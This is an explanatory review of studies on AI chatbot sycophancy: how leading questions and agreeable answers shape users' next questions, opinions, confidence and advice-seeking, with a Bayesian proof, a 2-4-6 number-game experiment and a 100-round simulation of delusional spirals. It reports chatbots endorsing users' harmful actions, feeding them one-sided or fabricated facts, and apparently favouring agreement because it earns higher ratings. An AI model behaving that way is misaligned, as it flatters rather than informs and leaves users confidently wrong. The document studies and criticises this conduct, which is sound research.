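### How people's beliefs affect their questions

The effect of leading questions also depends on how often people ask them. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more about each one. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned.

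On every topic, people tended to search in the direction of what they already believed, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. Only a minority of the search terms leaned at all, from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The man with the high reading is similarly asking about something he chose himself and has a personal stake in.

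Only 8% of this second group said they had picked their search term to confirm what they believed, and excluding that 8% hardly changed the result. People can therefore ask a leading question while honestly trying to find something out, and they are unlikely to notice.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics and 1,658 people, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. The words alone do not seem to have caused this, because beliefs did not differ when the researchers gave 251 people different search terms about caffeine but secretly showed them all the same results.

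Another experiment replaced the Google results with answers from GPT-3.5. Each of the 774 participants read an answer to one of two opposite queries. Afterward, the two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The experiment therefore covers the first two links of the loop, from leading question to slanted answer and from slanted answer to changed belief. But the participants did not write the queries, which were more one-sided than most people's own search terms, and they could not ask follow-up questions.

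Not all research on searching has found this. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports an experiment in which searching online reduced belief in misinformation whatever goal the researchers gave people. The drop was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support for it. A page of search results may include a correction that the searcher did not want. A chatbot gives one answer, so if that answer leaves out the correction, there are no other results on the screen where the user might see it.

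### From a headline to the next search

Much less research follows people from an answer to their next question. The most detailed experiment concerns news searches, not chatbot conversations. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) had 600 Americans search for news six times in a row. Each time, participants typed a query, saw three headlines from Google News, chose one to read and typed a new query about anything they liked.

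Poudel and colleagues measured how closely a headline and a query matched by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. They then used a statistical model to predict the next query from the previous query, which had a weight of 0.728, and the chosen headline, which had a weight of 0.398. The headline's weight is about 35% of the total, so they attribute 35% of the next query's direction to the headline and 65% to the previous query.

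These percentages compare two weights in a model, so they do not show that the headline caused 35% of what people typed next. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane Florida", chooses a headline about where the storm will land, and then searches for "hurricane path". The last query resembles the headline, but they may have wanted to know the storm's path from the start and chosen the headline for that reason.

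Poudel and colleagues tried to deal with this by pairing each follow-up query with a random headline instead of the one the person had picked, then comparing the similarity of these pairs with that of the real ones. The real pairs were more similar by 0.036, a small difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They take this as evidence that headlines influence later queries. But unless the random headlines were on the same subject as the ones they replaced, part of the difference must come from people staying on one topic. A random headline about baseball would match the query "hurricane path" less well than a hurricane headline would, even if nobody had read either.

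The experiment also had a randomised part, which is a better test of whether headlines lead people to searches that bring up more of the same kind. The researchers assigned some people to see mostly one kind of headline, such as headlines about conflict, political strategy or individual events, while a control group saw the top results. After the first round, people shown mostly conflict headlines made searches that brought up more of them than the control group's searches did, by 8.9 percentage points (P = 0.015). But this result is not statistically significant after a standard correction for testing several kinds of headline. The other kinds had smaller or inconsistent effects.

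However, the conflict and strategy groups wrote queries that were less similar to the headlines they had just chosen than the control group did. Poudel and colleagues suggest that such headlines draw attention to the more emotional side of a story, but the conflict group did not use more emotional words. People who saw headlines about individual events did write more concrete queries than those who saw headlines about broad trends, so the headlines seem to have affected the style of the next search as well.

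The influence of earlier headlines on queries faded, with the similarity between them falling slightly, by 0.0048, each round. People who saw the same kind of headline in every round also did not make searches that increasingly brought up that kind. This is some evidence against a loop that strengthens with each turn, but six searches take only a few minutes, and people could change the subject whenever they liked.

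Chat could have a stronger effect than a headline because a chatbot's answer responds to the user in their own words and stays on the screen as the conversation continues. But the effect could also be weaker, because a full answer may satisfy the user's curiosity and leave them with nothing more to ask. In either case, an answer might change the next question without changing the user's beliefs, just by introducing new words to ask about.

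### From a chatbot's answer to the next question

In an early experiment comparing chatbots with ordinary search, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used a web search page, and others used a conversational search system built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

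The researchers classified every query by whether it supported the person's existing opinion, then subtracted the share that opposed it from the share that supported it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for web search and 15 to 16 for conversational search, whether or not the system showed its sources. People made about three and a half queries each, so this amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people. Their opinions did not change measurably, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when they later read two new articles, people who had used conversational search showed a stronger preference than web searchers for the one they agreed with.

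This result does not show that the chatbot's answers caused the one-sided queries. People may express more of their opinion when writing to a chatbot than when typing keywords into a search box. If so, they would do this from the first message, before reading any answer.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 213 people conversational systems that reinforced their opinion, challenged it or stayed neutral. People's queries were more biased when the system reinforced their opinions. Since the systems differed only in the slant of their answers, the answers must have influenced what people asked. This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot's agreement can lead to more leading questions. However, researchers had instructed the system to take sides, and the experiment was one short session about political issues, so it cannot show how the effect would develop over weeks.

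Leading questions also become harder to recognise as a conversation goes on. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, analysed what users wrote in 8,133 real conversations with chatbots. In 50% of the conversations from a commercial collection and 45% of those from a public one, the user's last message left out something relevant they had mentioned earlier, such as a budget or a correction. They could omit it because the chatbot still had the earlier messages. An assumption can go unstated in the same way. If the man has already blamed coffee, he may ask only "How long will it take?", which looks neutral on its own.

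Tannenbaum, who works at an AI-search company, left the chatbots' replies out of the analysis, so it cannot show how an answer changes the next message. In both collections, about one follow-up message in five introduced a new kind of requirement. Users may have added some of these requirements in response to something the chatbot wrote, and may have planned to mention others anyway.

Many chatbots also suggest the next question, as an offer at the end of an answer or as a button to tap. A suggestion can carry the user's assumption forward or introduce a new one. Offering the man a two-week plan for giving up coffee would take his theory for granted, while offering to explain how to measure blood pressure at home would help him test it. If he taps a suggestion, the chatbot has written his next question, whatever he believes about coffee. GPT-4 did something similar in the convenience-store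 experiment when it asked a witness about an accomplice the witness had not mentioned.

Researchers could test whether a suggested follow-up influences more than the next question by giving everyone the same answer, varying only the suggestion below it, and then removing the suggestions. If people who had seen the offer of a coffee plan were still asking about coffee in their own words several messages later, the suggestion would have had a lasting effect.

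## Trials of chatbots that agree with their users

Several research groups have instructed chatbots to support whatever each participant already thought, then compared these participants with people who had talked to a different kind of chatbot or to none. The trials measured opinions, confidence, decisions and where people turn for advice. None tested whether the chatbots changed how people remembered an event.

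### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

Chatbots side with users in personal disputes much more readily than other people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed the action in 47% of the statements about harmful actions.

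The paper's best-known finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps. The human rate for the forum posts was zero because the researchers had picked posts where the human verdict went against the user. For the other two sets, the rates cover only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model did so for 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful statements. The 47% endorsement rate for harmful statements is therefore roughly a tenth of the full set, which is still worrying.

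Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do. The table shows how the endorsed group differed from the criticised group on seven-point scales.

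| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author changed how much the reply influenced participants' judgements, although they trusted it more when they thought a person had written it.

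The effects were smallest for real conflicts, even though a live conversation gave the chatbot more chances to influence people. People may have been harder to sway about a quarrel they had taken part in than about one they had just read. It is also less clear that participants were wrong to feel they were in the right, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, according to a 2025 preprint of the same paper.

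This third experiment came close to testing memory, because it began with people recalling a real event. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might affect what people later remember of the quarrel. But the reported outcomes were judgements and intentions. Comparing people's accounts of the conflict before and after the conversation would have shown whether their memories changed too.

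### Stronger political opinions

Agreement can also strengthen long-held opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary version, another with a version that affirmed their views, and a third with a version that questioned those views. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

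*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on extremity. These shifts are small, but they followed one short conversation about subjects on which most Americans have already heard many arguments.

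In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of facts from that of validation. When the chatbots offered facts, the agreeable version left people with more extreme opinions than the challenging version did. When they offered none, Iyer reports no difference between the two versions. One-sided facts therefore seem to explain most of the effect, as facts did in the persuasion trials. A chatbot could also give the woman who saw the van one-sided facts, for example about how often van drivers run red lights.

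Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A chatbot that agrees with someone's politics may make them feel better about their judgement in general. If so, they might also be less inclined to question their memory, but the experiments did not test this.

### Three weeks of advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The largest lasted three weeks and randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers built the topics around doubtful decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because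 uncritical support could do the most harm in such cases.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot and to people close to them. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the agreeable group than in the neutral group. By the end, people in the agreeable group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as their friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think they were less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, which made those people less impressive by comparison.

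Most of these effects did not grow over the three weeks. The change in where people would seek advice appeared early and persisted. People's mood and certainty after each conversation stayed level or declined slightly. Only their feeling that the chatbot understood them grew, and it grew fastest in the agreeable group. The chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, so stored information about users cannot explain this growth. People may have got used to the chatbot or learned how to explain themselves to it.

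Participants' certainty did not grow, which is some evidence against a loop that strengthens with every conversation. It is a weak test, though, because participants moved between topics instead of returning to a single belief that could strengthen. Someone who discusses the same quarrel 12 times might still become more certain each time.

A separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests a less direct way that agreement could help a mistake persist. They had 592 people discuss a personal problem with an agreeable or neutral chatbot and then think about raising it with someone close to them. People who used the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). These effects on expectations are modest, and the researchers did not study the real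 conversations. But if the woman who saw the van felt the same way, she would be less likely to discuss the accident with another witness who remembers an amber light.

### Trials that found less harm

A chatbot that agrees too much could still do more good than harm if it also gives useful information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide an investment and how much tax someone owes. Each participant made ten of these decisions. For each one, they first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot or after talking with one for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

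The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, whereas under the simple model of a chatbot that follows the user, it should have driven them further apart. Without a chatbot, the choices of the two groups differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22. With a more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

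This surprised most experts. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they had not considered. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also moved closer together when it stated more facts or when a larger share of its arguments opposed the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and so discount what they read. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

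These decisions were new to the participants, who had only just formed a leaning and had little reason to defend it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to people's identity, such as politics and personal conflict. If information pulled participants back from their first leaning, a chatbot would agree with the woman without correcting her, because it has no information about her traffic light.

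Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also report a null result. They had 200 people discuss three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was ordinary, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one was instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. With each version, participants changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions.

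However, this measure counts movement in either direction, so it would miss a difference if one chatbot strengthened opinions while another weakened them. There is slight evidence of this pattern. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 26% to 28% for the others. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version but only 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, though the overall difference between versions was not quite statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. With about fifty people per version, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

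In their second trial, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback from one of the same four versions. The emails improved by similar amounts in every group. But complaining about the wrong headphones is fairly easy, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that this may have left little room for better feedback to make a difference.

### How the comparison changes the estimate

These trials disagree partly because they compared the agreeable chatbot with different things. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, it made its users' opinions 2.68 points more extreme than a conversation about pets did. If the same users were instead compared with users of the challenging chatbot, which made opinions less extreme, the difference would be 4.96 points, nearly doubling the estimate of harm.

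| Comparison | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Whether people would be better off without the advice | An ordinary, sycophantic chatbot brought opposite choices 0.22 standard deviations closer (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
| A conversation about something else | Whether agreement changes an opinion from where it would have been | Opinions became 2.68 points more extreme (Rathje and colleagues) |
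| A neutral chatbot | Whether active agreement does harm by itself | People were no more certain of their views (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| A challenging or critical chatbot | How far apart agreement and challenge leave people | People felt 1.04 points more in the right after discussing a real conflict (Cheng and colleagues) |

The neutral comparison in the third row makes the results of Cheng and colleagues look less alarming. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, over the three weeks, people who used an agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used a neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, or less willing to see that person's perspective, than a neutral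 conversation did. Blaming someone else is slightly different from feeling in the right, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Still, part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found probably arose because criticism made people feel less in the right.

The effect on self-image is similarly uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person after three weeks with an agreeable chatbot than after three weeks with a neutral one.

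A neutral chatbot is hard to build. Cheng and colleagues did not include one because people often took replies that were meant to be neutral as mild approval. Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model remove affirming language from the replies, but a reply can leave a mistake uncorrected without affirming anything. Suppose a neutral chatbot explains to the woman how insurers treat drivers who run red lights, and an agreeable one adds praise for her clear memory to the same explanation. Both replies treat the light as having been red. Researchers who compared the two might find little difference and conclude that agreement was harmless, when both chatbots had reinforced the error. To test effects on memory, they would also need a chatbot that explicitly leaves open what colour the light was.

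### Why people prefer agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with the unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, then choose one to continue with. The agreeable version was chosen by 54.6%. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were about 13% more willing to return to the agreeable adviser.

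People can prefer a chatbot that agrees with them while recognising that they get more from one that challenges them. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), a Korean article by Lee (2026), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those who talked to a validating chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again than those who talked to a challenging one. The challenged group felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed messages. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

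Users may not recognise the slant. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic replies "objective" or "honest". This is understandable, because someone with a mistaken belief will think a chatbot that agrees with it is correct. The woman can't tell whether the chatbot has evidence that the light was red or is only repeating what she wrote.

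According to the newsletter article *Designed to Agree*, respondents in one study wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more, and Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But participants in Naveed and Fain's discussion trial rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one, with averages of 3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust.

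In a separate test that repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants never saw these tests, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate chatbot. They may have disliked the way the objective version expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects.

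Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings and benefit when users come back, so users' preference for agreement affects what developers build. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and they suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model's release. Companies do have some reason to limit obvious flattery, since it can embarrass them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it excessively sycophantic.

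The incentive to make chatbots agree even more looks weaker. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's trial found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between their ordinary and sycophantic versions. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024. Users may already be getting about as much agreement as they want, which would give developers little reason to increase or reduce it.

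### What affirmation is good for

Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal problem with an agreeable or neutral chatbot. People rated the agreeable one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. In the three-week study, people also consistently felt better after talking to the agreeable version. Even brief comfort may be valuable to someone who is upset and has nobody to call.

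Agreement is also often justified. A person who asks whether it was wrong to leave a miserable job may have made a good decision, and a chatbot that always argued the other side could make them doubt it for no reason. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing someone's actions when they ask for ordinary advice is not always harmful.

The comfort did not lead to wider benefits over the three weeks. When people feel understood by someone close to them, they tend to become more open to being wrong and to feel better about their relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in intellectual humility, or in how well people felt others understood them, compared with the neutral chatbot. Emotional well-being did not differ between the three chatbots either. Three weeks may be too short for such benefits to appear, though people did become slightly less satisfied with their social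 lives in that time.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of another possible benefit of praise, which is that it makes criticism easier to accept. The chatbot's opposing arguments were not associated with a larger change in people's choices when it also gave more supporting arguments. This evidence is only correlational, because they did not randomly vary the mix of support and criticism.

Three studies give a better reason to think that chatbots could keep the comfort with less of the harm. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, users enjoyed the conversations because of the validation, but their opinions became more extreme because of the one-sided facts. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not add to the effect of a sycophantic reply. In Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, flattery predicted people's choices less well than the balance of arguments did. A chatbot could therefore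 tell the woman that seeing the accident must have been upsetting, and help her with the claim, without telling her that the light was red.

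## A number game and a simulation that test whether agreement misleads careful reasoners

In some of these trials, people grew surer of themselves after a chatbot agreed with them, which vanity or careless reading might explain. Two papers from early 2026 test whether this could also happen to an ideal reasoner, who gives every piece of evidence exactly the weight it seems to deserve. One combines a mathematical argument with an experiment, and the other uses a computer simulation. Both conclude that a sycophantic chatbot can make even this reasoner confident of something false.

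### How evidence should change a belief

The ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule. They start with the odds that a claim is true, then multiply them by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the woman who saw the van thinks the light was equally likely to have been red or amber, so the odds on red are 1 to 1. A shopkeeper then tells her it was red. If someone who had watched the junction would say "red" 80% of the time when the light was red and 20% of the time when it was amber, her odds on red should rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

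Suppose the shopkeeper saw nothing and is only repeating what she told him the day after the accident. He would say "red" whatever the colour had been, so his remark should leave her odds at 1 to 1. But if she has forgotten telling him, she will treat him as an eyewitness and still end up at 80%. Her arithmetic would be correct, and her only mistake would be about where his remark came from. A chatbot that repeats her account can mislead her in the same way.

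### Examples that fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a biased way of choosing examples. A user sees some evidence, guesses the pattern behind it and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and give examples as they occur in the world, while a sycophantic one gives the kind of examples that would turn up if the guess were right. The user mistakes these for unbiased examples and applies Bayes' rule to them.

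A small invented case shows the result. A hundred people are deciding between theory A and theory B, and each gives A a 60% chance. Example X turns up 75% of the time if A is true and 25% if B is true, while example Y turns up 25% of the time if A is true and 75% if B is true. Sixty people tell the chatbot they think A is true, and forty say B. The chatbot then picks an example for each person as if that person's guess were true.

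| | See example X | See example Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who guess A | 45 | 15 |
| 40 people who guess B | 10 | 30 |
| Belief in A afterwards | 82% | 33% |

The average belief in A across all hundred people is still 60%. It would be 60% whichever theory was true, because the truth did not affect which examples the chatbot chose. With an unbiased chatbot, the average would have risen to 70% if A was true and fallen to 45% if B was true.

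Batista and Griffiths prove this for any number of theories. Let *h* be any theory, *g* the guess that a user tells the chatbot, *d*₀ the evidence the user started with, and *d* the new example. Then p(*d* | *h*) is the probability of *d* if *h* is true.

1. By Bayes' rule, the user's new belief in *h* is p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀) ÷ *S*. Here *S* is the probability that the user gave to seeing *d* at all. To calculate it, add up p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀) for every theory.
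2. Users name each theory as often as they believe it, and the chatbot chooses an example to fit. The actual probability of *d* is therefore the total of p(*d* | *g*) × p(*g* | *d*₀) for every possible guess, which is *S* again.
3. To find the average new belief, multiply the belief in step 1 by the probability in step 2, and add up the results for every possible example. *S* cancels, which leaves the total of p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀). The probabilities p(*d* | *h*) add up to 1, so the answer is p(*h* | *d*₀), the belief that users started with.

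Each kind of example turns up exactly as often as users expected, so on average the examples give them no reason to change their minds.

Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Someone who guessed A and sticks to it keeps seeing mostly X and becomes more confident each time. After many rounds, about sixty of the hundred people would be nearly certain of A and about forty nearly certain of B, whichever theory was true. With an unbiased chatbot, all of them would eventually have reached the right theory.

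The average stays exactly the same only if people name theories in proportion to how much they believe them. If all hundred had named A, their favourite, the average would have risen to 70% after one example, even if B was true. This barely weakens the argument, because the rise would still be unrelated to the truth. The argument also doesn't require the user to be biased. The people in Leung and Urminsky's experiments chose slanted search terms, but this user only says what they think and then reasons correctly.

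### The 2-4-6 game

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a version of a classic puzzle. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to work it out by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tends to propose 8-10-12 and feels encouraged when it fits, even though 1-2-3, which breaks the suspected rule, would have fitted too. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 found it eventually.

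Testing a guess this way is often sensible, and Batista and Griffiths note that it is close to the best strategy when what one is looking for is rare. But it fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every test then comes back positive.

In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the numbers instead of the participants. The 557 participants, recruited online, started with 2-4-6, wrote down what they thought the rule was and rated their chance of being right from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them a second set and later a third, and they guessed the rule and rated their chance again after each one. Each person used one of five versions of the chatbot.

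| Chatbot | How it chose the numbers | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but conflict with the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | As it liked, with instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | As it liked, with instructions only to run the game | 5.9% |

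People who saw random numbers were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the default chatbot. They were also much less confident. Between the first round and the third, confidence fell by 56.8 points with random numbers and by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot. It rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 points with the confirming one. Since most people never found the rule, losing confidence was usually the right response.

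The main prediction that the confirming chatbot would lead to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one failed, as chance could easily have produced the gap between 8.4% and 14.1% (P = 0.143). The default chatbot led to significantly fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (P = 0.043), and the usual 95% confidence interval just includes no difference.

Batista and Griffiths also call the default chatbot's behaviour indistinguishable from that of the confirming one. The two did not differ significantly in discoveries (P = 0.686) or in confidence (P = 0.159), and they met the criteria for equivalence on both measures in further tests. But for discoveries, any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points counted as equivalent, which is twice the default chatbot's discovery rate. The evidence that the default chatbot raised confidence is stronger than the evidence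 that it matched the confirming one.

More people also dropped out of the random group than the confirming group, with 16.1% never giving a final confidence rating compared with 1.8%. Those who gave up may have been the people who found the puzzle hardest, which would make the random numbers look more helpful than they were. To limit this, the researchers kept partial answers that their registered plan would have excluded. Drop-out cannot explain the main result, though, because about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule if another 16% had stayed and failed.

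Surprisingly, random numbers worked twice as well as numbers chosen to conflict with the person's guess, possibly because some conflicts were too small. The set 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers", a rule the researchers counted as wrong. A random set such as 10-4-8 would rule out both. If this is right, a chatbot that challenges only a user's latest claim may leave a more basic assumption unchallenged.

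The default chatbot probably did most of its harm through the numbers it chose rather than through praise, because people with the agreeable chatbot found the rule at least as often as those with the default one. Similarly, one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the trial by Rathje and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons for the chatbot's choice of numbers. For example, it may have treated a guess as a request to verify it, or it may have learned in training that agreement earns higher ratings.

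This experiment includes more of the loop than most of the earlier ones, because what people wrote influenced the next numbers they saw, and those numbers could change what they wrote next. However, the session took about five minutes, and the participants had no personal stake in the rule. They were also learning something new, so the results provide little evidence about how agreement affects an existing memory.

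### A simulated conversation of 100 rounds

Three rounds are too few to show where such a loop might end. Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington therefore simulated conversations of 100 rounds, prompted by reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to chatbots. The trade publication PPC Land gives a detailed account of the simulation. The user is trying to answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In this simulated world they are safe. Each round has four steps:

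1. The user voices one of the two views. The more she believes a view, the likelier she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one item to her.
4. She takes it as an ordinary fact and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever most supports the view the user has just voiced, true or not. The *sycophancy rate* is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. The chatbot is not set up to convince her of either view, so any drift towards one comes from the exchange itself.

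A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. Chandra and colleagues called a spiral catastrophic if that confidence ever reached 99%. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0% to 100%, and the user always started at 50% confidence.

It takes little evidence to reach the threshold. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. A fact that supports the false view is 1.5 times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds of that view by 1.5. A fact against the false view divides the odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of facts for and against it matters.

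| Items for the false view minus items against it | Odds on the false view | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

An impartial chatbot has only about a 0.8% chance (two-thirds to the 12th power) of ever giving the false view a lead of 12, because the facts favour the truth by 60 to 40. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the false view.

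Under the simulation's rules, about three-quarters of users would end up on the side of the view they happened to voice first. PPC Land slightly overstates this when it reports that the first view determined which way a user went, because she can voice the other view in the next round.

Some of this harm comes from fabrication alone, so Chandra and colleagues added a chatbot that fabricated items at random, regardless of what the user had said. If it did this in every reply, the evidence would resemble a series of coin tosses. In 100 tosses, heads gets 12 ahead of tails at some point about 23% of the time. Always fabricating in favour of the user's view roughly doubles that rate, because each fabrication tends to push her further in the direction she is already going.

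Even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, catastrophic spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot. But at that rate, the loop cannot sustain a false belief by itself. A user who is almost certain of the false view voices it nearly every time, but only about 46% of the items she hears support it, and the remaining 54% should correct her belief over time. Once the rate passes one in six, most of what she hears supports the false view, and her belief can sustain itself.

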